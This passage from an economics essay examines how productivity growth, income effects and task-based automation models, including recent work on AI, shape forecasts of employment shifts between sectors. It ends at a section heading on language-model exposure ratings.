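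Suppose that a legal opinion takes ten hours, eight spent searching documents and two talking to the client, and that software doubles the speed of the search every five years. The total falls to six hours, then four, then three, then two and a half. Output per hour rises by 67 per cent in the first five years, then by 50, 33 and 20 per cent in the following five-year periods. Although the software improves at a constant pace, the occupation's productivity growth slows from a rate like that of manufacturing towards that of a string quartet. Because the two hours with the client remain, faster searching can never raise output per hour more than fivefold.

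This matters for any forecast that extends a recent trend. Someone who extended this firm's productivity growth from its first five years would predict rapid growth for decades and, if e is below one, a long decline in its share of employment. Both predictions would be too strong, because the remaining hours of conversation would make up a growing part of the cost and limit the fall in both the price and the number of lawyers.

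### The income effect

Ngai and Pissarides assume that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same way if they face the same prices. Clark's evidence on food contradicts this, and so do household surveys. Comin and colleagues dropped the assumption. With s for a sector's share of consumer spending and p for its price, their demand equation for any two sectors is:

log(s_i / s_j) = (1 − e) log(p_i / p_j) + (1 − e)(h_i − h_j) log C + constant

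The first term is the price effect and the second is the income effect. In the second term, C is real consumption, roughly what people can afford after allowing for prices, and h is a number for each sector that controls how strongly demand for its output grows with income. The same equation describes the ratio of workers, because a sector's employment moves in proportion to spending on it. The effect of C does not fade as people get richer, whereas earlier models had usually tied the income effect to subsistence needs, making it important in poor countries and negligible in rich ones.

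The cross-country estimates of h are 1 for manufacturing, 0.02 for agriculture and 1.17 for services. With these values, if real consumption quadrupled and relative prices did not change, spending relative to manufactures would fall by about 44 per cent for food and rise by only about 11 per cent for services. American household data give an h of 1.65 for services and a lower e, which imply that the same quadrupling would almost double spending on services relative to manufactures. Both sources, and Indian survey data, show spending moving away from food and towards services, but the size of the shift towards services is far less certain than the size of the shift away from food.

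In an October 2019 draft, Comin and colleagues concluded that income effects account for over 75 per cent of structural change. The June 2020 draft narrows this to over 73 per cent of the within-country changes that the model predicts. They let the price and income terms of the equation vary separately and compared each result with the total. For employment in agriculture relative to manufacturing, price effects alone gave 2 per cent of the predicted variation and income effects 98 per cent. For services relative to manufacturing, the shares were 27 and 84 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent because prices and incomes move together, and attributing all of the overlap to prices leaves 73 per cent for income effects.

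Once each country's average sector shares are set aside, the model accounts for 29 per cent of the remaining variation in employment shares. That is about twice as much as the two leading alternatives account for, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Income effects make up the larger part of what the model does explain.

Timo Boppart, by contrast, found in 2014 that price and income effects had contributed about equally to the growth of services in the post-war United States. Comin and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to an assumption about e. In Boppart's equations, customers respond less to prices as they grow richer, whereas Comin and colleagues hold e constant. When they generated artificial data from their own model and analysed it with Boppart's equations, prices appeared to explain four times as much of the change. The estimated split between the two effects therefore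 depends partly on which equations the economist chooses.

Quantities provide a separate check. If e is below one and only the price effect operates, people spend a growing share of their money on services but buy less of them relative to goods, because services keep getting more expensive. Ngai and Pissarides noted that, in international comparisons, the quantities people buy shift much less than the money they spend, and took this as evidence for the price effect. Comin and colleagues agree that prices matter, but in their data the relative quantity and relative money value of services have a correlation of 0.87, whereas the price effect alone would make it negative. The two findings make sense together if rising incomes increase both the relative quantity of services and relative spending on them, while rising prices partly offset the increase in quantity.

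I would therefore treat "three quarters" as a high estimate for a real and probably dominant force.

The income effect also weakens in rich countries. Income elasticities, weighted by share of spending, have to average one, since a household that spends 1 per cent more must spend it on something. A sector that takes up most of the budget therefore can't be far from the average. Comin and colleagues calculate an income elasticity for services of 1.29 in Tanzania in 2000, but only 1.04 in the Netherlands. In a country like the Netherlands, about four fifths of workers are already in services, so few are left to move there from goods, and movement between different services matters much more.

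### A forecast for high-skill services

Yan Liu, an economist at the World Bank, built a model that keeps agriculture and manufacturing but splits services in two (Liu 2024, *Generative AI*). High-skill services are information and communication, finance and insurance, and professional, scientific and technical services. They pay well, use a lot of digital technology and are easy to trade across borders. All other services are classed as low-skill, a misleading label because the group includes surgeons and teachers. It also includes building workers, whom Clark would have counted as secondary. Liu puts health care and education in this group because they are hard to trade and use less digital technology.

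Her equation for a sector's share of employment, L, contains both forces in one line:

L_i = constant × A_i^(e − 1) × Y^(h_i − e)

Y is real income. With e below one, a sector loses workers as its own productivity rises and gains them as the whole country gets richer. Liu sets e at 0.5 and h highest for low-skill services, at 1.8, compared with 1.6 for high-skill services and 1.4 for manufacturing. Productivity grows by 8 per cent a year in agriculture, 4 per cent in manufacturing, 2 per cent in high-skill services and 1 per cent in low-skill services.

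With these numbers, high-skill services gain workers only while real income grows faster than about 0.9 per cent a year. As labour moves into low-skill services, where productivity improves slowest, income growth falls towards 0.38 per cent, so high-skill services must eventually lose workers. In the simulation without AI, their share of workers rises from 1 per cent to a peak of 8 per cent in year 60, while low-skill services employ 83 per cent after a century.

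Liu models AI by raising the rates of productivity growth. If AI raises productivity growth in high-skill services from 2 to 3 per cent a year, the sector needs income growth of almost 1.4 per cent to keep expanding, and income growth falls below that rate much sooner. Solving her equations with these values gives a peak of a little over 6 per cent around year 42. Her two other scenarios are more optimistic.

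| Scenario | What AI changes | Employment in high-skill services, compared with no AI | Real income after 100 simulated years, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-skill services only | Their productivity growth rises by half | Peaks earlier and much lower | 2.4% higher |
| All four sectors | Productivity growth also rises by 5% in agriculture, 10% in manufacturing and 40% in low-skill services | Lower, but higher than if AI improves high-skill services only | 19% higher |
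| All sectors and new products | In addition, people want more high-skill services as they get richer (h of 1.7) and substitute more readily between sectors (e of 0.6) | Peaks higher and at a higher income, then falls faster | 28% higher |

The productivity percentages are increases in the growth rate, so a 40 per cent rise raises productivity growth in low-skill services from 1 to 1.4 per cent a year. The income gain in the first scenario is tiny because the sector that AI improves employs few people and then loses some of them. Baumol made the same argument about factories.

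The years in Liu's simulation do not correspond to calendar years. Simulated income grows by about a third in the first year, and Liu compares the simulated century with the United States between 1700 and 1950. Her figure of 8 per cent productivity growth in agriculture is also far above the 3 per cent she reports for the world between 1950 and 2010. The simulated peak in high-skill services' share of employment is too low to serve as a forecast, since these services already employ about 20 per cent of American workers. Liu attributes the gap partly to exports, but a version of her model with growing net exports of these services reaches only 12 per cent.

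The shape of the curve is more robust than its numbers. High-skill services decline in Liu's model because of an assumed gap in productivity growth, rather than because she assumes that people want low-skill services more as they get richer. She admits that the income elasticity of high-skill services is hard to measure, because firms buy most of them and households buy some only rarely. But with her other baseline values, h for high-skill services would have to be above 3.1, instead of 1.6, for the sector to avoid decline in the long run. With AI in the first scenario, h would have to be above 4.4.

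She warns that poorer countries may face what she calls "premature de-professionalization", by analogy with the early peak in manufacturing that Rodrik described. A country that imports better technology while it is still poor needs fewer workers to meet the demand for high-skill services at each level of income, so employment in these services peaks earlier and at a lower level. They now employ between 13 and 20 per cent of workers in rich countries but no more than 4 per cent in lower-middle-income and poor ones. Even in India and the Philippines, which are known for exporting them, the figure is at most 3 per cent.

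Trade can reverse the price effect, however. A small country can export more without driving down the world price, so its exporters behave as if e were very large. If AI raises productivity in its accountancy firms, the country gains accounting jobs. If AI lowers the world price and local firms fail to keep up, the country may stop producing these services altogether. It would then export farm products or manufactured goods, or only commodities if its factories fell behind as well. Whether a country gains or loses accounting jobs from the same software can therefore depend on whether its own firms adopt it.

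Liu acknowledges the model's limits. It contains no capital, so it can't show income moving from workers to the owners of machines. It leaves out purchases between businesses, which probably understates demand for high-skill services, since firms need lawyers and programmers to produce other things. It also assumes that trade costs nothing and that workers are identical and change sectors freely, so a laid-off analyst can start work as a nurse the next day on the same pay. The experience of the former telephone operators who ended up in lower-paid jobs suggests that this last assumption leaves out a lot. The model helps predict where jobs may eventually be, but it shows very little about what happens to the people who lose them.

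### Work that people value because a person does it

The behavioural economist Alex Imas uses the income effect to argue for a more hopeful view of where labour will move. In his 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, he assumes that machines can produce almost any commodity cheaply. Prices fall, real incomes rise, and people spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where a human being is part of what the customer pays for. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, tailors and live performers. Because these jobs stay hard to automate, Baumol's cost disease pushes still more spending towards them, and what used to be a budget problem for schools and hospitals becomes a source of employment.

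Imas also offers a reason why demand for such work should keep growing. He argues that people want things partly because others want them and can't have them, and that a desire based on comparison with others is never fully satisfied. In his experiments with Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group would be excluded from getting it. With Graelin Mandel, he asked people to bid for art prints and varied the number of copies and AI's role in making them. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and of an AI-generated print by 21 per cent.

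The experiments show that AI can reduce the value of rarity in art, but not that patients will insist on human nurses, whom they hardly value for being rare. Imas extends the argument to care and teaching mainly by reasoning. Spending data are more relevant. In an American survey for 2022, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas also cites Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer households devote a larger share of their spending to labour-intensive goods and services.

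The best objection comes from the economist Philip Trammell, evidently the author of a reply beneath the essay. The reply points out that these data compare rich and poor people at one moment, when everyone can buy the same things, whereas over time inventors add new things to buy. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is close to zero. People spend the money on recordings, films and games instead. If AI speeds up the invention of new products, the same could happen again. Comin and colleagues' result doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers three broad sectors and gives no separate estimate for work that people value for its human element.

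Imas answers that craftsmen lost out because most households were too poor to refuse a cheap machine-made shirt, and that people may return to human-made things once machine-made goods cost very little. That may be right, but it is a prediction about people richer than any population so far. His claim is also narrower than his critics sometimes suppose, because he accepts that labour's share of total income may fall and limits the argument to rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the shift. Another reader doubted that the gains would reach most people even in the United States. If they went mainly to a small group of owners, demand for teachers and carers would depend on what that group chose to buy.

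The relational sector is defined circularly, as Fourastié's sectors were, because a job leaves it as soon as customers accept a machine. Imas avoids this problem where he names occupations, because readers can then check whether people keep paying for human therapists and teachers. He says the categories he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. The forecast would fail if that number fell steadily while incomes rose.

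### Productivity growth as an input

None of these models explains why machines automate one kind of work before another. Ngai and Pissarides assume a rate of productivity growth for each sector and calculate what follows. Comin and colleagues use observed prices, which already reflect any past automation. Liu assumes that AI has the most effect in high-skill services, based on ratings of how exposed each occupation is to it, and Imas assumes that AI will make commodities cheap.

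The forecast depends on the assumed productivity growth rates, which come from outside the model. If robots raised productivity in low-skill services by 2 per cent a year while productivity in high-skill services grew by only 1 per cent, workers in Liu's model would move towards law, finance and software, and employment in low-skill services would peak and then decline. With other growth rates, the same model could support the opposite careers advice.

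In one version of the model, instead of fixing productivity growth in advance, Liu assumes that it rises with a sector's share of workers, because a larger sector attracts more research and passes on more practical knowledge. This fits the evidence from patents, and it implies that services should now attract most of the effort to automate. But Liu still has to choose a coefficient for how readily each sector's work improves, and estimating these coefficients for AI would require knowing which tasks it can do.

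## Models that explain which tasks machines take over

Economists who study automation directly usually model tasks rather than sectors. In a task model, a firm assigns each task needed to make its product to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, so these costs determine the order of automation. The same rule applies to farms, factories and insurance companies, so the model itself doesn't imply that any particular sector will automate first.

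### When a task passes to a machine

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write the rule as an inequality. A firm uses a machine for a task whenever

ψ_k / ψ_l ≥ r / w

Here ψ_k is how much of the task a machine does in an hour, ψ_l is how much a person does, r is the hourly cost of the machine and w is the hourly wage. A machine that costs a third as much per hour as a person only has to work a third as fast to do the task at the same cost.

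The next table uses invented figures, with every worker costing $30 an hour and every machine $10. A machine is therefore worth using once it produces at least a third as much per hour as a person.

| Task | Sector | Cost if a person does it | Cost if a machine does it | Machine's hourly output relative to a person's | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing an insurance claim | Tertiary | $7.50 | $0.50 | 5 | Machine |
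| Making a spot weld | Secondary | $0.10 | $0.01 | 3.3 | Machine |
| Picking a tray of strawberries | Primary | $2 | $3 | 0.22 | Person |
| Making a home care visit | Tertiary | $30 | $200 | 0.05 | Person |

Suppose that machines were once more expensive and that their cost has fallen at the same rate for all four tasks. Insurers would have switched first, when machines cost fifteen times what they do now, and car makers next, when they cost ten times as much as now. Strawberry growers would switch once the cost fell a third below today's level, and home care agencies only once it fell 85 per cent below. The first and last tasks automated would both be tertiary.

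Higher wages have the same effect as cheaper machines. At a wage of $45 an hour, picking a tray by hand costs $3 and the strawberry machine breaks even, while the home care machine would break even only at $200 an hour. The same harvester can therefore pay for itself in a rich country and lose money in a poor one.

In practice, costs do not fall evenly across tasks. A better robot hand would make it cheaper to pick fruit and to help someone dress, but not to process insurance claims. Economists can use the rule to predict the order of automation only if they already know what machines can do and at what price, and they have to get that information from another source.

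In the standard task model, moving a task from people to machines directly reduces demand for labour and labour's share of national income, according to lecture slides from MIT (2026). Higher productivity can offset some of this, depending on how customers respond to lower prices.

### Routine work

Computers gave economists their first large test of a forecast based on tasks. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defined a task as routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Examples include calculation, record-keeping, a bank teller's repetitive transactions and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. It classed legal writing, managing people, cleaning and driving a lorry as non-routine, because nobody could write out the rules. A driver can get through city traffic but cannot explain how in enough detail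 for a programmer to use the explanation.

Offices, shops and factories all contain both routine and non-routine tasks. Autor and his colleagues therefore expected computers to replace people in parts of the work in every sector, and to make people doing the non-routine parts more productive.

In "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane matched official descriptions of what each American occupation requires to census and survey data on who worked in it between 1960 and 1998. They ranked jobs on a scale of 100 by how much of each kind of task they involved in 1960. Between 1970 and 1998, the average score fell by 8.7 points for routine information work and 4.3 points for routine manual work. It rose by 11.5 points for directing and planning and 6.8 points for analytical work.

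Autor and colleagues divided the workforce into 140 industries and separated the changes in tasks inside industries from those caused by workers moving between them. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, movement between industries accounted for about 60 per cent of the rise in routine manual work and 68 per cent of the rise in analytical work. In the 1990s, changes inside industries accounted for 73 per cent of the fall in routine information work and 90 per cent of the fall in routine manual work. This matters for the three-sector model because employment figures for sectors, or even for 140 industries, don't show most of a shift like the one in the 1990s.

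Two further results suggest that computers were the cause. Industries with more routine work in 1960 used more computers in 1997, although routine work explains only a tenth of the variation in computer use. The industries that later computerised fastest did not differ significantly from the others in how their tasks changed during the 1960s. The measures are crude, however. Finger dexterity stands in for routine manual work, for instance, and the officials who compiled the job descriptions sampled few service jobs.

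The list of non-routine tasks has become a poor forecast of what AI can automate. Autor and his colleagues expected computers to help people with legal writing and medical diagnosis and to have little effect on lorry driving. They explicitly tied these expectations to the technology of the time, and noted that neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, had so far played little part in computerisation. A system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules, so a machine can take over a task that is non-routine in their sense. This doesn't affect the cost rule, which applies to any machine.

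Many routine jobs, in offices as well as factories, paid middling wages. As employers cut them, employment grew in low-paid manual work and highly paid professional work, a pattern that economists call job polarisation. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011), in *Explaining Job Polarization*, studied 16 European countries and concluded that the automation of routine work was the most important cause. Moving work abroad also contributed, while changes in how countries set wages explained little. The published version, *Explaining job polarization* (2014), covers 1993 to 2010 and finds that polarisation took place both within industries and through shifts between them, so industry alone does not explain which jobs grew and which shrank.

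### Which part of the job the machine takes

Two occupations can lose routine tasks to the same computers and see opposite changes in employment and pay. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) reports that the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same years, the number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

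Autor and Thompson trace the difference to the tasks that remained. Computers took over the simpler parts of an accounting clerk's job, such as recording transactions, and left the problems that need training to solve. Fewer people could do the job that remained, so it paid more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the parts that had needed some expertise, such as working out prices and checking stock against specifications. What remained was mostly counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone can do, so more people could enter the occupation and pay fell.

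The argument depends on each worker having to do all the tasks that machines leave. If an employer could hand the hard problems to one specialist and the simple ones to somebody else, losing the simple tasks would not restrict who could be a clerk.

To test the idea, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They measured expertise by the words in each description, treating rare words that appear mainly in one field, such as masonry or ornithology, as signs of specialised knowledge. In occupations that lost their less expert tasks, pay tended to rise and employment to fall relative to the rest of the economy, while the opposite tended to happen in occupations that lost their expert tasks. This helps to explain why automating routine work reduced employment without consistently reducing wages.

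The number of tasks had a separate effect, since occupations that lost more tasks than they gained also lost jobs. An employment forecast therefore has to consider both how much of a job machines take over and how difficult that part is. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because firms needed only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it became, and not because qualified people were scarce.

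### Weak links

Most products need several tasks, and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A shop with perfect stock records still needs someone to fill the shelves. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. They describe the problem with another elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a producer can replace one task with another. The e in the sector models measures how easily customers can replace one product with another.

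Take a product made from two equally important tasks, with σ at 0.5. If a is the amount done of the first task and b the amount done of the second, output is

1 / (1/a + 1/b)

Output is 0.5 with one unit of each task. A machine then takes over the first task and improves without limit, while a person keeps doing one unit of the second.

| Amount of the machine's task | Output | Share of total payments that goes to the machine's task |
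|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0% |

An infinite improvement in half of the work only doubles output. Most of the gain comes early, and the machine's share of payments shrinks as its task becomes plentiful. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output rises by only about 35 per cent.

Business spending on computers suggests that σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income going to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power had grown enormously. If businesses could easily have replaced other tasks with computing, the share should have kept rising. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if software became infinitely productive at everything it now does, American output would rise by about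 2 per cent with σ at 0.5, because software accounts for about 2 per cent of the economy. The same change for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 50 per cent with σ at 0.5 and by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3.

### How much past growth depended on automation

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much automation had contributed to American productivity growth. They used official accounts for the whole private business sector and for agriculture since 1950, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. These accounts record output, labour, capital and capital's share of income, but not which tasks machines did.

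To fill that gap they used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry, including only tasks that people could in principle do and that existed throughout the period. They then asked it what percentage of each task machines had done in different years, and averaged the answers. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

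In the model, switching a task from a person to a machine does not immediately raise productivity, because a firm switches exactly when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in private business, machines improved by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at their own tasks.

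They then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over another task after 1950. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The figure is so high because of weak links. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered, while the tasks still done by people would have limited output. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42 per cent.

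The last column of the table gives the share of growth that would have disappeared in each industry. Productivity here means output relative to labour and capital together.

| Industry | Clark's sector | Automation frozen in | Productivity growth per year (%) | Remaining human tasks automated per year (%) | Growth lost, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All private business | All three | 1950 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 87 |
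| Agriculture | Primary | 1950 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 28 |
| Computers and electronics | Secondary | 1987 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | Secondary | 1987 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 57 |
| Retail trade | Tertiary | 1987 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 50 |
| Software and publishing | Tertiary | 1987 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 50 |

Differences between the industries do not follow the three sectors. Productivity grew as fast in retail trade as in car making over those thirty years, and automation accounted for about half of the growth in both. This is evidence against the resistance claim, at least for shops, although people still did about half of retail tasks at the end of the period. Farming depended less on new automation than private business as a whole did, partly because capital already earned a large share of farming's income and partly because its machines had the smallest advantage over people. Up to 1.5 points of farming's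 3.3 per cent annual growth came from other sources, which could include biological improvements such as higher milk yields.

### How far to trust the 87 per cent

Jones and Tonetti call their count of automated tasks "heroic measurement", and it is the weakest part of the study. It relies on an AI tool's judgement of what machines did on farms and in factories decades ago. They considered hiring research assistants to search the historical literature but chose the tool instead, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. In their published instructions, they tell the tool not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised, which may tilt the list towards automated work. For the car industry, they ask it to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agricultural version.

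If machines actually took over tasks at half the rate the tool reported, their minimum lead over people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The study would then no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. The industry results depend on the same counts.

The loss also depends on σ. It is 57 per cent instead of 87 with σ at 0.1, and 134 per cent with σ at 0.5, so productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in slides they presented in January 2026 and reported the 134 per cent as their main result, along with 39 per cent for agriculture. The lead of machines over people was 5 points or more in the February abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), and 3 in the March version. A summary of a talk that month, Balsinde (2026), in *Past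 Automation and Future AI*, attributes only "around half" of past growth to automation. Much of the change in these figures comes from the lower σ rather than from new data.

The frozen economy is also artificial, because engineers who could not automate more tasks would have worked on something else. Most growth in private business plausibly depended on extending automation to new tasks. If the tool's counts are roughly right, the minimum loss exceeds half for every σ in the March paper, but in the January slides it is only 45 per cent when σ is zero (when one task cannot replace another at all). The figure of 87 per cent is much less certain.

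### How long people stay in a partly automated sector

Weak links keep people working in a sector long after machines have taken over some of its tasks, as the hours with the client did in the legal opinion example. Suppose an insurer's claims department has 100 staff, who spend half their time on simple claims and half on disputed ones. If a machine takes over the simple claims, the department still needs 50 staff for the same number of claims, however fast the machine becomes. Staffing falls further only when a machine can handle disputes or customers make fewer claims.

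Displacement of this kind therefore happens in steps. Between steps, being the weak link protects the workers who do the remaining task for a time. But they also become more valuable, which raises their pay (w in the automation rule) and makes it worth building a machine to replace them.

The rates that Jones and Tonetti estimate give a rough idea of how long automation takes. If machines take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, people will still do half of those tasks after about 41 years. At the 4.2 per cent they found for computers and electronics, it takes about 16 years to reach half. At either rate, the number of human tasks never reaches zero. Both calculations depend on the tool's counts.

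Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as looking after a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Most of these are tertiary, but in Clark's scheme rewiring belongs with building, in the secondary sector. Automation of a sector starts with its easiest task and finishes with its hardest, so the tertiary sector, which includes both insurance claims and dementia care, can be the first to start and the last to finish.

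Jones and Tonetti conclude that if AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 will be only 13 per cent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth becomes explosive around 2060, provided no essential task permanently needs a person. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues more generally that growth speeds up substantially only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

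Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, but companies have strong financial reasons to aim their research at whatever holds production back. People and machines may also do a difficult task together, which the model rules out. Parameters fitted to the past few decades may not describe AI, which in software engineering already behaves more like an additional worker than like a better tool.

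Coey's first point does the most damage to any estimate of how long people will stay, because it makes the length of the stay depend on the reward for ending it. The objection doesn't undermine the claim that scarce tasks limit output, but it may undermine the 41-year estimate. Coey has not built a model with these changes, so the size of the correction is unknown.

### A task model applied to generative AI

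In *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, Lennox and Dixon (2026) model the Australian economy with 45 industries and 97 occupations. Firms can have each task done by a person alone, by a person using generative AI (mainly large language models), or by equipment and AI without a person, whichever is cheapest.

In the main simulation, which Lennox and Dixon interpret as covering roughly two decades, people come to use AI in 46.7 per cent of the tasks they did before, and AI takes over 9.1 per cent completely. Clerical, administrative and sales occupations lose workers, while most manual occupations, including trades, gain them. This is the opposite of the shift that the popular version of the three-sector model would suggest. Changes within jobs are far larger than the moves between them, and amount to about two thirds of current work.

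The model holds the total number of workers fixed and has no unemployment, so job losses in one occupation must be matched by gains in others. It therefore cannot show whether displaced clerks find work. The economy in the model grows by 29.8 per cent, far more than in the cautious scenario of Jones and Tonetti. This gain depends heavily on how unevenly AI improves different tasks. If a few tasks improve enormously, the gain roughly doubles, though the pattern of winners and losers stays much the same.

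That pattern comes largely from data that Lennox and Dixon put into the model. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, had scored each occupation on how much AI could help its workers and how much AI could do without them. The model turns those scores into costs and calculates the effects on jobs and wages, so its forecast of which occupations shrink can be no better than the scores.

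## Ratings of which occupations AI can affect

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Scores like those in Lennox and Dixon's model are the closest thing economists have to a published list of the work AI will reach first, but the order of that list has changed with the technology. In 2019 a prominent economist ranked goods production as the easiest work to automate and professional services as the hardest. Since 2023, most ratings based on language models have put office and professional work near the top. In both periods, some service jobs scored far higher than others, so a worker's sector is a poor guide to that worker's exposure.

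### From a list of tasks to a score

Most ratings start from O*NET, a US government database of each occupation's tasks, abilities and activities. A panel of people or a language model then rates each task. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023) introduced the most widely used scheme, which counts a task as exposed if a large language model could at least halve the time it takes. Raters distinguish tasks that the model could speed up by itself from tasks that would also need extra software.

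The next table applies the scheme to an invented accounts clerk with a 40-hour week.

| Task | Hours a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to customers about unpaid bills | 10 | Exposed directly |
| Matching payments to invoices | 16 | Exposed with extra software |
| Settling discrepancies with warehouse staff | 8 | Not exposed |
| Filing paper receipts | 6 | Not exposed |

The clerk's score is 25 per cent (10 hours out of 40) if only direct exposure counts, 45 per cent if software-assisted tasks count half, and 65 per cent if they count fully. Eloundou and colleagues publish all three versions, once with ratings from people and once with ratings from GPT-4, so each occupation has six scores.

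To score an industry, researchers average the scores of its occupations, weighted by the number of workers in each. If four fifths of a car plant's staff are assemblers with a score of 10 per cent and the rest are clerks with a score of 45 per cent, the plant's score is 17 per cent. Researchers average the scores of a sector's industries in the same way to get the sector's score.

Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, although one clerk may spend all week on invoices and another on the telephone. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticises earlier indices for this and builds a British index meant to capture differences within occupations. An occupation's score also doesn't distinguish a machine that does a task from one that helps a person do it faster, so a score of 45 per cent for clerks does not mean that 45 per cent of them will lose their jobs.

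### Ratings from before language models

The best-known rating of this kind is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to find which job traits, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, separated the two groups, and applied it to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Office clerks, drivers and factory workers all ranked high, so the high-risk occupations cut across the three sectors.

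The ranking has held up better than the headline number. In the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), Georgieff and Milanez used a refined version of the rating to follow jobs in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by about 6 per cent in high-risk occupations and 18 per cent in low-risk ones. As evidence that technology usually changes occupations gradually, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Michael Handel of jobs once considered at risk. Frey and Osborne had estimated what machines could do, but many readers took their figure as an estimate of how many people employers would dismiss.

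Sachs (2019), in *R&D, Structural Transformation, and the Distribution of Income*, came closest to rating whole sectors. Drawing on Frey and Osborne among others, he argued that tasks had been hard to automate when they required a lot of expertise and followed no predictable routine. He placed five broad sectors on those two scales and compared their positions with labour's share of each sector's income since 1987.

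| Sector | Typical expertise | Predictability of the work | Labour's share of income since 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods (farming, mining, building, manufacturing) | Low to moderate | High | Fell from 61.7% to 48.9% |
| Basic business services (trade, transport, utilities) | Moderate | Moderate to high | Fell from 66.3% to 60.1% |
| Personal services (food, accommodation, arts) | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Unchanged |
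| Professional services (including health and education) | High | Low | Rose |
| Government | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Rose |

This is the best sector-level case for the resistance claim. The income figures fit it, but they are indirect evidence because labour's share can also fall when unions weaken, competition declines or production moves abroad. Sachs acknowledged these other explanations but thought automation was probably the most important cause. His goods sector also combines car plants with building sites, where work is much less predictable. He did not expect the ranking to last, and warned that AI could lead to "much more automation of high-skill tasks".

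Michael Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020) compared the wording of patents with the wording of job descriptions to give each occupation separate scores for robots, software and AI. Unlike the other two, AI was aimed at highly skilled work. Researchers still use these scores, and the *Global Automation Atlas* checks part of its own measure against the ones for robots. If each technology affects occupations in a different order, the three-sector model's single order from farm to factory to office could describe at most one of them.

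In *The Nature of technology, structural transformation, and the nature of work*, a 2019 draft, the trade economist Richard Baldwin gave a historical reason for the change. From 1870 to 1970, he argued, mechanisation mainly gave better tools to people who worked with their hands. After 1970, computers gave better tools to people who worked with their heads and gave employers better substitutes for manual workers. Office workers had been safe because computers could not think, but machine learning now provides substitutes for head work too. Baldwin noted that many studies still treated routine work as the only kind at risk.

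Baldwin's reasoning counts against the sequence claim even for the past. In his model, a machine that makes manual workers more productive expands the industries that use the most manual labour, so factories could automate quickly and hire at the same time. The order in which sectors gain or lose workers then depends on whether a new technology helps a group of workers or replaces them. Baldwin deliberately left out the effects of prices and demand, so the model isolates one force and cannot show how strong it was.

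### Language models reorder the list

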